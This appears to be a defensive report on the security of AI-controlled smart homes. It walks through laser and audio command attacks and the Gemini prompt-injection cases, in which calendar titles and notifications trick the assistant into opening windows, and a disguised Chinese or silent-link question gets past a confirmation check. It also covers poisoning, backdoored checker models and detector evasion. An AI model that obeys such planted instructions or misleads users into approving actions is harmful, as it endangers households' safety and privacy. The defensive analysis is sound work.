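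In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) found that the small microphones in phones and speakers respond to a laser as if it were sound when its brightness is varied to match a recorded command. With 5 milliwatts, the power of an ordinary laser pointer, they controlled a Google Home speaker from the far end of a 110-metre corridor. The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone but can aim through a closed window. The researchers expected an attacker to begin by telling the speaker to set its volume to zero, so that its spoken replies would not reveal the attack.

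Devices can detect both laser and ultrasound commands by comparing the signals from their microphones. The laser hit only one microphone, and none of the devices checked whether the others had picked up the same command. Ultrasound fades faster than audible sound, so a defence called EarArray checks for that faster drop in strength from one microphone to another.

### What speaker recognition fixed

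One remedy is for the assistant to obey only voices it knows. Smart speakers came with this feature switched off when Sugawara and colleagues tested them. Even with it on, Google and Alexa speakers stopped an unknown voice from buying things but let it unlock the door. Phones were stricter, but checked the voice only on the wake word. The researchers tried 18 artificial voices from a public website and found a match for the owner's voice on all four phones and tablets they tested.

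Google's help pages still present Voice Match, its voice recognition feature, mainly as a way to personalise answers. The smart speaker treats anyone whose voice it doesn't recognise as a guest and withholds personal results, such as calendar entries, though Google warns that someone with a voice similar to the owner's might get them anyway. Treating unrecognised voices as guests makes sense for a shared speaker, since a babysitter needs to be able to turn on the lights, but it leaves the home's devices less protected than the family's personal information.

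Speaker recognition also offers no protection when the real owner asks an innocent question and the command is in the material the assistant uses to answer it.

### Instructions hidden in recordings

Some newer assistants feed sound directly into a language model instead of converting it to text first. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on 13 such models. The attacks hid instructions in recordings that a user might ask about, such as a song to identify or a meeting to transcribe. To a listener, the altered recordings seemed to have a natural echo. Average success rates were 79 to 96%, depending on the type of misbehaviour. About ten seconds of audio was enough, and the attacker did not need to know what the user would ask.

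The attacker needed a copy of the model's weights. However, many audio models are public, and recordings prepared on public models also worked on three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI. Those agents made unauthorised tool calls in 41 to 65% of attempts. The researchers sent them sound files over the internet, so these figures don't show whether the attack would work if played aloud in a living room. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) describes an attack closer to those conditions, in which a hidden signal overlaps with the user's own speech and the sounds of the room.

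### How a calendar invitation opened the windows

Most attacks on assistants use text, which is much easier to prepare. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini with invitations, emails and shared documents. Gemini consisted of a central model, which planned the work, and several agents with their own tools, including one for the calendar and one for Google Home. The attack on home devices went like this:

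1. The attacker sends the victim a meeting invitation with instructions in its title. The only thing the attacker needs to know is the victim's email address.
2. Google Calendar adds the meeting, unless the victim has chosen to accept invitations only from known senders or after replying.
3. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events, and the calendar agent passes the titles to the central model.
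4. The malicious title imitates the markers that separate calendar data from instructions, so the model takes the rest of the title as new orders. These tell it to wait until the user says something like "thanks" and then use Google Home.
5. The victim thanks Gemini, and Gemini opens the windows, turns on the boiler or switches on the lights.

The delay in the fourth step got around one of Google's protections. Only the central model could start an agent, which was supposed to stop a poisoned calendar from operating the windows. But the central model had to read the calendar agent's answer to pass it on, so the attacker's instructions were already part of the conversation by the time the user said "thanks".

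The researchers ran the attacks on their own accounts and filmed the results. They used the Gemini phone app for the home attacks. In a statement in the paper, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with videos of real appliances responding. However, the paper does not report how often the commands worked.

### Fourteen scenarios and their scores

Nassi and colleagues describe 14 scenarios. Some affect a single conversation, while others plant a lasting memory, misuse the calendar's own tools, start another agent or open another app on an Android phone. Not all 14 were new demonstrations, since the disinformation attack came from earlier work by another researcher and the paper presents the worm as something an attacker could build from the email theft.

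To score the risks, they adapted a standard from the car industry. The impact of an attack is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects, each on a scale from negligible to critical. Its likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. For opening the windows, the scores are:

| Factor | Reason | Score |
|---|---|---|
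| Equipment | A laptop or phone is enough | 3 |
| Expertise | The attacker needs roughly a computing degree | 2 |
| Opportunity | The attack can happen at any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The attacker needs the victim's email address | 2 |
| Preparation | It takes less than a day | 3 |
| User's part | The victim does something they do often | 2 |

The likelihood is therefore

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

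which counts as "very likely" because it is above 2.4. The financial effect of opening the windows is negligible and the operational effect is minor, since somebody can simply close them. The safety effect is severe because a burglar could climb in, and the privacy effect is critical because someone could photograph the people inside. The worst of these determines the impact, so it is critical. A very likely attack with a critical impact is a critical risk.

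Phishing scores 0 for the user's part because the victim has to type in their own details. That lowers its average to 13/6, or about 2.2, which rates as only "likely".

| Scenario | Impact | Risk | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening windows | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Streaming video of the user | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing emails | Critical | Critical | Medium |
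| Worm spreading by email | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Phishing | Critical | Very high | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details | Severe | Very high | Medium |
| Turning on the boiler | Moderate | High | Low |
| Switching lights | Moderate | High | Low |
| Locating the user | Moderate | High | Low |
| Abusive messages | Moderate | High | Low |
| Spam | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| Deleting or adding events | Minor | Medium | Very low |
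| Downloading a file | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Negligible | Low | Very low |

The paper's main finding is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but the ratings in the table give 10 out of 14, or 71%. The researchers streamed video through both an invitation and an email, and they may have counted these as two threats, which would give 11 out of 15, or 73%.

The finding holds even if the likelihood scores are slightly too high. If every attack scored one point less on one factor, the risks rated critical would drop to very high, but the same ten scenarios would still be rated high or worse. However, "very likely" here means easy to carry out. None of the six factors measures how often Gemini follows an attacker's commands, or how many people would want to attack a stranger's home.

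### How far would defences reduce the risk?

The researchers reported their findings to Google on February 22, 2025. By late June, Google had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and classifiers that look for malicious instructions. Google said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations of them to check that these measures worked.

The last column of the table is not a test of those measures. It is the researchers' own estimate for a package of defences, some of which differ from Google's. They assumed that an attacker would now need a cluster of powerful processors, advanced knowledge of AI, details of Google's defences and months of preparation. The factors, in the same order as before, then give

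(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17

which counts as "unlikely" because it is below 1.2. This result is much more fragile than the earlier one. If an attacker with an ordinary computing degree could manage it, the total would rise to 8 and the average to 1.33. All six of the medium risks, including the opened windows, would then be high.

### Saying yes to a question nobody heard

Or Yair, who co-wrote the study, soon found a way past Google's defences. He reported it on August 17, 2025, and his employer, the security company SafeBreach, published it as *Gemini's Secret Affair* on June 3, 2026. This time the instructions arrived in phone notifications, so anyone who could send the victim a text, WhatsApp or Slack message could attack. The victim only had to ask Gemini's voice assistant to read out the notifications.

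At first, Google's changes held. Every time Yair told Gemini to open the window when the user next said "yes" or "thanks", it refused. But if Gemini asked whether the user wanted the window open and the user said yes, it obeyed. Yair concluded that a security check was comparing Gemini's last message with the user's reply, to see whether the reply made sense as permission. The attack therefore had to make Gemini ask for permission without the user understanding the question. He found two ways to do this:

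- Gemini asked about the window in Chinese, then asked in English whether that was all the user needed. A user who spoke no Chinese would probably take the first question for a glitch and answer the second.
- Gemini put the question about the window in the text of a link, which appeared on the screen but which the voice assistant did not read aloud. Aloud, it apologised for an error and asked whether the user was still there.

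In both cases, the user's "yes" opened the window. Putting the Chinese question inside the silent link combined the two methods and made the attack even harder to notice. Voice made the attack easier because Gemini turned on the microphone whenever it asked a question. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* notes that the danger was greatest when people were driving or otherwise not looking at the screen.

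With this method, an attacker could control windows, lights and the boiler, open web pages and start a Zoom call that streamed video of the victim. Gemini would not open addresses that Google considered unsafe, but Yair found that nearly any site that had been harmless for a while counted as safe. A page on such a site could redirect the phone to Zoom. He also had Gemini save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and schedule a task to read the user's messages every evening at eight. Neither action had worked with the earlier calendar attack.

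Google confirmed on November 14, 2025, that an improved classifier stopped these attacks. The fix was on Google's servers, so users did not have to install anything. *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside their tests. Such use could be hard to find, because the records would show that a user was asked about a window and said yes.

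### What a confirmation has to prove

The confirmation failed in Yair's attack because the attacker had written the question, and because the security check examined the text on the screen while the user relied on the sound. The attack did not depend on careless users, since a driver who answered the only question they could hear had done nothing wrong.

A useful confirmation has to show that the user noticed the question, understood it and was answering only that question. The language model shouldn't write the question, since the attacker may already control its output. Ordinary software can take the device and the action from the tool call and put them into a fixed sentence in the family's language, such as "Open the living-room window?" It can then show the sentence on a locked screen in the phone app, outside the conversation, where no message can change it.

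Doing this by voice alone is harder. A smart speaker could stop the model, play the fixed sentence in a distinctive voice and accept only a reply that repeats the action, such as "open the window". A stray "yes" would not be enough. Somebody in the room could still give the reply, so the front door would still need a code.

As with saved memories, the assistant should ask only about things that matter, or people will say yes out of habit.

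### Telling a command from the television

An assistant can mistake conversation between people, or something on television, for a command, even when no attacker is involved. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PromptShield Home*, staged such situations in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. Their 17 scored video clips included conversations between people, commands on a screen, a yoga pose that looked like a fall, a real fall, and genuine commands to the assistant. For each clip, the system had to decide whether to carry out a proposed action, block it or ask the user. It should have acted in three of the 17 clips.

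The simple detectors in the comparison look for a wake word, a body position or a phrase on a screen. The other systems use language models that can also process images and, in some cases, sound. "Specialists" are three copies of a model that consider who is being spoken to, whether the action is safe and whether anyone has authorised it. In "arbitration", one model judges between the decisions of two others.

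| System | Acted when it should not (of 14) | Acted when it should (of 3) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors | 14 | 3 | 17.6% |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 | 76.5% |
| Vision model with a transcript of the speech | 4 | 0 | 58.8% |
| Audio-visual model | 1 | 0 | 5.9% |
| Specialists | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| Arbitration | 1 | 1 | 64.7% |

The specialists had the highest accuracy, at 14 out of 17 (82.4%), but they blocked everything, so a switched-off speaker would have scored the same. Arbitration scored 18 points lower, although it was the only model-based system to carry out a genuine command. When most situations call for no action, a system can achieve high accuracy by doing nothing.

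It can also make a cautious system look bad. The audio-visual model scored 5.9% because it asked the user in 16 of the 17 clips, and the researchers counted asking as correct in only one of them. A parent who had really given a command could still have had it carried out by answering. But when the researchers ran a version of this test five times, the model's decision varied between runs in 16 of the clips, so its questions seem to have come from instability more than good judgement. None of the model-based systems raised the alarm for the real fall, and a person lying on the floor may be unable to answer a question.

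Zhang and colleagues therefore report two separate rates: how often a system acts when it should not, and how often it acts when it should. The second rests on only three clips. If a model carries out a share p of genuine requests, its chance of missing all three is

(1 − p)³

A model that got half of such clips right would miss all three 12.5% of the time, and one that got 63% right would miss all three about 5% of the time. A model that acted wrongly in 19% of situations would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score on the other 14 clips. Several systems made the same mistakes, which makes bad luck less likely, but they all saw the same clips. Rerunning a model on one staged fall does not show how it would handle a different one.

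Only three clips involved commands from a screen or loudspeaker, and the researchers did not design them to defeat a particular model, as a real attacker would. The researchers noted what a simple detector would do with each clip instead of running one, and real detectors would miss some events. The vision model received no audio, so it unsurprisingly did not respond to spoken commands, though adding a transcript did not help.

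The detectors correctly handled exactly the three clips in which the vision model wrongly took no action. Always choosing the right system of the two would have made 16 of the 17 decisions correct, but nobody has built a judge that can do this. For falls, a practical version might use a motion sensor to raise the alarm and a model to check whether the person is just doing yoga. However, the vision model needs about 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it would not fit on a normal hub.

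### Comparing the defences

A message might contain a hidden instruction to open the window. In another home, a parent might have the assistant read out an ordinary message and then ask it to open the window. A good defence blocks the hidden instruction and allows the parent's request.

| Defence | Hidden instruction | Genuine request |
|---|---|---|
| Content classifier | Fails if the classifier recognises it | Works, except after a false alarm |
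| Confirmation in the conversation | Succeeds if the user misunderstands the question | Works after one extra answer |
| Confirmation with fixed wording on the phone | Fails unless the user approves without reading | Works if the phone is within reach |
| Separating instructions from data | Fails if the separation is complete | Works |
| Blocking sensitive tools after reading outside content | Fails | Refused until a new conversation |

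Content classifiers inconvenience users least, because most people never notice them, but they are weak against attacks that use new wording. Google had a classifier in place by June 2025 but needed a better one to stop the attack that Yair reported in August. The public accounts do not cover how the improved version performs against attacks that Google has not seen.

Classifiers for sound have done worse. Chen and colleagues asked a model to check whether its own answers matched what the user had wanted. This check caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings. Checking inside the model for excess attention to the recording caught 93%. When the attacker reduced that excess, detection fell to 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. This method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which usually only its maker has.

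Asking for confirmation helped even when it wasn't a planned defence. An attack that read the calendar and emailed its contents succeeded only 59% of the time against one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, partly because the model often asked the user before sending an email. Nobody was there to answer, so the experiment does not show how many users would have said yes. The inconvenience depends on how often the assistant asks. The audio-visual model in the smart home test would have interrupted the family over nearly every conversation and television programme.

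Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data deals with the cause. A language model receives the user's request, the maker's rules and a stranger's message as one stretch of text, and nothing reliably shows who wrote which part. SafeBreach calls this a "magic box" and considers existing defences insufficient while it remains. Telling the model to be suspicious is not enough. When Chen and colleagues added a warning and examples of attacks to the model's instructions, the success rate for most types of misbehaviour fell by less than seven percentage points.

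A stronger design splits the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and makes the plan, such as "find the time of the next meeting, then set the heating for an hour earlier". The other reads the calendar but has no tools, and may return only a time. Ordinary software passes that time to the thermostat. An invitation title that mentions windows can't make them open, because the plan contains no step for windows and a time can't contain an instruction.

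The attacker could still send a false meeting time and leave the house cold. The design also rules out some useful requests. If a parent says "do whatever the plumber's message asks", the plan has to come from the message, so the assistant must refuse or show the parent each step. Partial separation may achieve little. Gemini's agents did not share their working notes, but their answers still went to the model that controlled everything else. Nassi and colleagues based their lower risk estimate on a set of measures that includes stricter isolation, but they did not test it.

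Blocking the assistant's access to tools is cruder and easier to enforce. Once the assistant has read anything from outside, ordinary software refuses its calls to the lock, the windows and the cameras, regardless of the model's output. The block has to last as long as the outside text stays in the conversation, because an instruction in that text can be written to take effect only when the user later says "thanks". The block also has to cover anything the assistant saves to memory from that text, or the instruction could take effect in a new conversation.

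Google's block stopped every delayed command that Yair tried until he exploited its exception for users who had said yes. Without that exception, a parent who had listened to their messages on the way home would have to start a new conversation or use the app to open the garage. That extra step is acceptable for a garage door but irritating for a lamp, so the block should cover only devices that could let someone in, show the inside of the home or hurt somebody.

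Choosing those devices by name leaves gaps. In November 2024, Willison (2024) quoted a Google help page which said that Gemini could not perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors, and that users would get a link to the Home app instead. Windows were not among the examples, and the calendar attack opened them a few months later. A maker could instead group devices by what they can do, so that a motorised ground-floor window has the same protection as the front door.

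Users can also keep outside text from reaching the assistant. On Android, they can turn off Gemini's access to notifications, as Jungco explains, but then it can't read messages aloud in the car, where many people most want that feature.

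## How the attacks combine and how a home can limit the damage

An intruder with a stolen password can corrupt a model, and a tampered model can give an intruder access to other devices. Repairing one part of the damage often leaves the rest in place.

### A false record that outlasts the password

Suppose the hub in the example household mutes the front-door camera's alerts whenever it predicts that someone is at home. For each hour of the day, it checks records from the last 20 weekdays in the family's cloud account. If someone was home at that hour on more than half of those days, it predicts that someone will be home. The house is normally empty at 14:00.

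1. An intruder logs in with a password that a parent also used elsewhere.
2. The intruder edits the records of the 12 most recent weekdays to show somebody at home at 14:00.
3. The hub retrains overnight. The share for 14:00 is now 12/20, or 60%, so the hub mutes the alerts.
4. A parent notices the strange login, changes the password and signs out every device.
5. The alerts stay muted at 14:00.

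Each new weekday replaces the oldest one in the record, but the eight oldest are genuine, so the share of false days stays at 60% for eight weekdays. It takes ten genuine weekdays to bring that share down to half, so a burglar has two working weeks after the password change.

The family or the maker could break this chain at any step. A passkey would block the login. If the account could read old records but not change them, the intruder would have to fake the family's presence day by day. The hub could check the record against the front-door lock's log before retraining, and ask a parent to approve the new routine before using it. A fixed rule could keep the alerts on unless a family member's phone was at home. After the password change, restoring the old record and retraining would end the attack the same night.

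The effects of false data may last longer in a model that keeps adjusting its old weights. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Haider, Nadeem and Rahman, 2026) describes poisoned behaviour as persisting through later clean training in small neural networks that control car chargers and solar panels. The simulated attack was severe, repeating each poisoned round 50 times at 20 times the normal learning rate.

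### A tampered model that reaches the lock

Now suppose a parent who likes to experiment downloads a new prediction model for the hub from a publisher with a familiar-looking name.

| Step | What would stop it |
|---|---|
| The parent downloads a model file that contains hidden code | A file format that cannot carry code, or a signature check |
| The hub loads the file, and the code runs with the hub's full rights | A separate user account for the model |
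| The code copies the access tokens stored on the hub | Storage that the model's account cannot read |
| The attacker uses a token to watch the camera, and attacks the vacuum over the home network | Narrow, short-lived tokens and a separate network |
| The attacker tells the lock to open | A PIN that the lock checks itself |

If the parent deletes the model after the fourth step, the attacker still has the tokens and may still control the vacuum. Kulkarni, Mylonas and Vidalis (2026) point out in *P3CRID* that home devices typically share one local network, so an intruder in one device faces few barriers to the others.

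P3CRID is a method of threat modelling, which means working out in advance what could go wrong and how to prevent it. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that six established methods suit software developers and organisations better than households, which have no security policy and cannot be made to install updates. Using their method means asking whether anything can go wrong in the home, whether the owner can reduce the risk, and which entry points each threat could use. The answers need regular revision because every new device or remote connection can add an entry point.

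The researchers evaluated P3CRID by interviewing industry professionals, so it is unclear how well an ordinary family could use it. They also give all home devices equal priority because the devices share a network. This makes sense for entry points, since an attacker may reach the lock through a cheap bulb, but an unlocked door could still harm a family more than a light that fails.

### Limits outside the model

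Some controls work whether the attacker poisoned the model, replaced it or stole a password. The simplest is a fixed limit in ordinary software between the model and the device. For the thermostat, it could be

T_set = min(max(T_model, 16), 23)

where T_model is the temperature the model asks for and T_set is the one the heating receives, both in °C. The model, the assistant and the cloud account should all be unable to change the limits, so that changing them requires somebody at the thermostat. In the same way, the lock should check the PIN itself. If the hub stores the PIN for convenience, anyone who controls the hub has it too.

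Haider and colleagues put similar limits on their chargers but warn that the limits do not fix a poisoned model. A charger could still draw the maximum permitted power all the time, and a thermostat with a poisoned model could heat an empty house to 23 °C all winter.

### Grading actions by harm

A household can set stricter controls for actions that could do serious or irreversible harm.

| Action | Worst likely harm | Can the family undo it? | Suitable control |
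|---|---|---|---|
| Switching a lamp | Annoyance | Immediately | None |
| Changing the heating within its limits | Discomfort and cost | Within hours | A log entry |
| Locking the door | Somebody is shut out | Yes, with a key | A log entry |
| Unlocking the door | Burglary or assault | No | A PIN at the lock |
| Sharing live video | Loss of privacy | No | Approval on a phone |
| Turning on the oven | Fire | No | A button on the oven |
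| Deleting logs or backups | Loss of evidence and clean copies | No | A week's delay and a notice to every adult |

Opposite actions, such as locking and unlocking a door, can need different controls. Duration matters too, because turning off the heating for an hour is harmless, but leaving it off for a freezing week could burst a pipe. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for irreversible actions, but notes that strict rules can block unusual but harmless requests.

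Least privilege makes some actions impossible. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) gave AI agents a temporary Home Assistant token that an authorised user could cancel at any time. The agents could control devices and write automations but had no tools for the operating system or network settings, and the researchers left critical devices out of the test home. When asked for restricted information, the agent tried to get it with the tools it had and failed. This was an informal check, and a determined attacker might have tried harder.

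### Sensors, manual controls and clean copies

A second sensor helps only if the attacker can't falsify it along with the first. Two motion sensors that report through the same hub give little protection against an attacker who controls it. A door contact wired directly to the alarm would be more independent.

Every important device also needs a manual control that works without the AI, such as a metal key for the lock, a dial for the heating and a shutter for the camera. The family should try these before an emergency, since a key left inside the house won't help anyone who is locked out.

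Logs should record each action, who or what requested it, and which version of the model was running. An intruder who can delete the logs can hide the attack, so a copy should be kept where the family's main account can add entries but not change or delete them. Kulkarni and colleagues note that most homes have no useful logs or monitoring.

The hub needs backups of its model and data that are known to be clean. If it keeps 14 daily backups and the family discovers an attack three weeks after it began, all 14 may contain the false data. A monthly backup on a disconnected drive could still be clean.

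### Checking a robot's plan before it runs

Fixed limits work poorly for household robots because the harm can come from a combination of ordinary steps. Pouring bleach into a cup, putting the cup on the table and using it to serve coffee are all simple movements. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, use a language model to check the whole sequence, wherever the plan came from:

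1. Remove objects that are irrelevant to the plan from the description of the home.
2. Give the checking model the next action, the actions so far and the current state of the remaining objects.
3. If the model judges the action malicious, stop the robot.
4. Otherwise, have a language model work out how the action would change the objects, save the result and go on to the next action.

The saved state should let the checker remember that the cup contains bleach, even if the robot spends the next ten steps doing something else.

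To test PROTEA, the researchers took 750 harmless plans from a household simulator and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them. The behaviours covered fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, poisoning and the loss of important items. In easy cases the harmful steps were consecutive, at the start or end of the plan. In medium cases two to four harmless steps separated them, and in hard cases at least five did.

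The table compares PROTEA with simply giving the model the whole plan and a full description of the home. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious plans that the checker caught.

| Checking model | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
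| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

With these three models, PROTEA caught at most slightly more attacks than the simpler method and raised more false alarms. For example, when the models judged one step at a time, they flagged a robot for approaching a bin or throwing away clean towels. PROTEA did help three other models, which had caught only 51 to 79% of malicious plans with the simpler method. All six models are now old, so a maker would have to repeat the comparison with current ones.

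The checkers most often missed the loss of important items. In one plan, the robot threw away a box with medicine inside, which looks like tidying unless the checker tracks what is in the box. The six categories leave out direct injury to people, such as the cut hand in the same team's earlier robot attack.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real home, where nearly all plans are harmless. If one plan in 10,000 were malicious, a checker that caught it but also stopped 1% of harmless plans would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one.

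Another plan checker, RoboGuard, applies safety rules to the robot's surroundings. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. It also notes that RoboGuard checks plans only before they run and can't undo a harmful action. PROTEA and RoboGuard were tested separately, so we can't tell from their figures which is better.

### What if the checking model is compromised?

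PROTEA assumes that the checking model is trustworthy. If a maker uses the same backdoored model to plan and to check, one trigger could produce a harmful plan and also get it approved. The chance that a harmful plan gets through is

P(harmful plan) × P(checker misses it, given that plan)

If a trigger works on the planner 99% of the time and an uncompromised checker misses 5% of harmful plans, about 5% of attacks get through. If the trigger also disables the checker every time, 99% get through.

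Using a checker from another developer makes a shared backdoor less likely, though both models may have learned from the same poisoned web pages. An attacker might also hide instructions to the checker in an object's name or a label that the robot reads, so the checker should receive as little outside text as possible. It should be able to block actions but not start them, so that a compromised checker could approve a bad plan or stop the robot from working, but could not give it new orders. Limits on the robot's speed and force, and a physical stop button, should work even if both models fail.

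### Detectors that learn normal behaviour

A detector can also look for events that don't fit the household's habits. An early example is the system that Sikder, Babun and colleagues (2019), in *AEGIS*, built. It represents the home as a row of ones and zeros showing which sensors and devices are active, and estimates how likely one state is to follow another:

P_ij = N_ij / N_i

Here N_i is how often the home was in state i, and N_ij is how often state j came next. Suppose there was movement in the bedroom 200 times, and the bedroom door opened next in 150 of them. The probability of that change is 75%. If movement in the bedroom was never followed by movement in the hallway without the door opening first, the probability of that change is zero, and Aegis treats it as suspicious.

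The researchers collected more than 55,000 events from 15 people over ten days and staged attacks such as using a stolen door code. With one resident, accuracy was 95.5% in a one-bedroom home and 91.2% in a two-storey home. With four people in the two-storey home, accuracy fell to 87.0% and false alarms rose from zero to 11%. Removing the motion sensors cut accuracy there to 61%.

Aegis improved when it retrained on alarms that residents had marked as harmless. But an intruder with the family's login could mark a break-in as harmless, and the detector would learn to accept the next one. Sikder and colleagues also assume that data from the hub and cloud is sound, so their results do not cover the edited occupancy record.

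Habits also change with the seasons, so these detectors need retraining even without an attack. *Semantic-aware Graph-guided Behavior Sequences Generation with Large Language Models for Smart Homes* (2025) describes using artificial behaviour records to retrain them.

### False readings that look normal

An attacker who knows what a detector accepts can stay within it. Haque, Ngouen and colleagues (2023), in *SHATTER*, studied a heating and cooling system that tracks which room each person is in. Its detector groups past visits to each room by arrival time t and length of stay d, and draws a boundary round each group. A 25-minute visit to the bathroom at 14:00 may fall inside a boundary, while a three-hour visit would not. The attacker's problem is roughly to

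choose i to maximise C(s + i), keeping every (t, d) inside a boundary

where s is the true readings, i the false additions and C the energy cost. The system might then cool an empty kitchen because it believes that both residents are cooking.

The researchers simulated a month in two real homes, using recorded data. In one home, normal heating and cooling cost $244.69. An attack that ignored the learned detector raised this to $775.83, but the detector would have flagged most or all of its false readings. The detector limited the damage from an attack designed to avoid it, but that attack still raised the cost to $549.58, more than double the normal amount.

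How the detector set its boundaries made a large difference. A method called k-means had done better against simple attacks for three of the four residents, but it let the cost reach $745.04 under the designed attack. Its boundaries were too wide because it had included every odd visit in a group. A maker who tested only simple attacks could have chosen the worse detector.

The attacker had to know the control system and the detector completely, and the damage also depended on how many sensors they could access. Secretly switching on appliances added about $125 to the month's cost when the attacker could falsify readings in all four rooms, but only $34 when they could do so in two. In the other home, the figures were $60 and $5. Protecting even some sensors separately can therefore be worthwhile. In a model home built for the study at 1/24 scale, with light bulbs standing in for people, an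 hour's attack raised energy use by 78%.

Newer work suggests that attackers can succeed with less knowledge. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) tested false readings against several power-grid detectors, assuming the attacker had only limited knowledge of the system. The attack evaded the best-performing detector in each run 72.7% of the time on average, compared with 4.2% for an older method. A home has far fewer sensors than a grid, so these rates may not apply to homes.

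### Language models as detectors

A language model could in principle raise the alarm and explain what is wrong. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,400 examples, half of them normal. Some were snapshots of 62 devices, which might show an unlocked door in an empty house, and others were sequences of events, which might show a tap running for hours.

| Model | Snapshots: problems found | Snapshots: false alarms | Sequences: problems found | Sequences: false alarms |
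|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 29.7% | 79.8% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 47.2% | 91.0% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 5.5% | 48.8% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 41.8% | 59.0% | 40.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best combined score for precision and recall on sequences, at 67.6%, but a program that always raised the alarm would have scored 66.7%. The models were also poor at naming the devices responsible. Giving them a few worked examples helped, and models released since may do better. The test used problems made by editing normal records, so it does not show how well a model would detect a real attacker.

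### Recovering in the right order

1. Cut off access. From a clean device, change passwords and door codes, end all sessions, cancel tokens and disconnect the hub from the internet. Use the manual controls in the meantime. Where an abusive partner may be responsible, plan this step with a support service first.
2. Preserve evidence. Save the logs, the list of logins, the current model and its data before resetting or restarting anything.
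3. Restore the model from a copy made before the attack.
4. Discard the data collected since then, or check it against another source.
5. Delete false memories, automations and faces.
6. Retrain, and watch the result for a few weeks before restoring the AI's full permissions.

The data has to be checked before retraining. In tests on image models, *Potion* (2024) reports that full retraining removed only 40.7% of the poison on average, because some poisoned examples were still in the training set. The paper's own method, which alters the trained model, removed 93.7%. A family that doesn't know which days are false can discard all data recorded since the first suspicious login, because losing a month of heating habits does little harm.

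A maker can't discard data as easily if thousands of homes contributed to it. The maker may instead try unlearning, which adjusts the model to remove the effect of particular examples. A common form increases the model's error on the poisoned examples, then trains it on clean data to repair the side effects. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports 85 to 87% recovery in text summarisers, with almost no loss of quality. *PDLRecover* (2025) describes earlier methods for federated learning that rebuild the shared model from stored updates, but storing every home's updates exposes private information.

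Haider and colleagues warn that a model can forget the poison and still be unsafe. It might no longer reproduce the attacker's answers, yet overload a charger in rare conditions. They therefore add a penalty during unlearning whenever the model breaks a physical rule, for example

(max(0, P − P_max))²

where P is the power the model requests and P_max the safe maximum. The penalty is zero below the maximum and grows quickly above it. In their simulation, this removed the poison and restored safe behaviour. A thermostat maker should likewise test a repaired model on the coldest nights as well as on average ones.

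Deleting a false memory can also fail. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems for AI agents, some of which mark outdated facts as invalid but keep them. Two systems, one of them only with a non-default setting, returned both a cancelled rule and its replacement. They always ranked the cancelled rule higher, and agents took the unsafe action in more than two-fifths of trials. The scenarios mostly concerned workplace rules, but a note that lets Daniel in could likewise remain in memory after a correction. After deleting it, the family should ask the assistant who may enter, then ask again in a new conversation.

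Reading memories one at a time may not reveal an attack. *MemPoison* (2026) describes false memories that are harmless separately but dangerous together, and others that have no effect until a particular event occurs. Deleting everything from the same source or period as a suspect memory is safer.

### Why a factory reset may fail

A factory reset clears a device's local settings, but the hub may log back in to the family's account and download the same false occupancy record. If the parent restores last week's backup, the tampered model may come back with it. Some devices also keep their built-in model in storage that a reset does not rewrite. A reset does not revoke tokens the attacker has already copied or clean other infected devices, and it can erase evidence of the attack.

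The family could let the assistant manage the recovery, but the assistant may be compromised or do the job badly. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested six language models on 25 problems such as failed automations, conflicting sensor readings and faulty updates. The best model scored 48.6%, with a margin of error of ten points, although newer models may do better.

| Task | What residents can do | What only the maker can do |
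|---|---|---|
| Access | Change passwords and codes, cancel visible tokens | Close flaws in the cloud service and cancel hidden tokens |
| Evidence | Save the app's logs and note the dates | Save the server's logs and the version of the model it sent |
| Model | Reset learned routines, or restore a model they installed themselves | Check and replace a built-in or cloud model |
| Data | Delete suspicious days, faces and recordings | Remove poisoned data from training sets and retrain shared models |
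| Memories | Delete them and test the assistant | Remove remaining copies from summaries, search indexes and backups |

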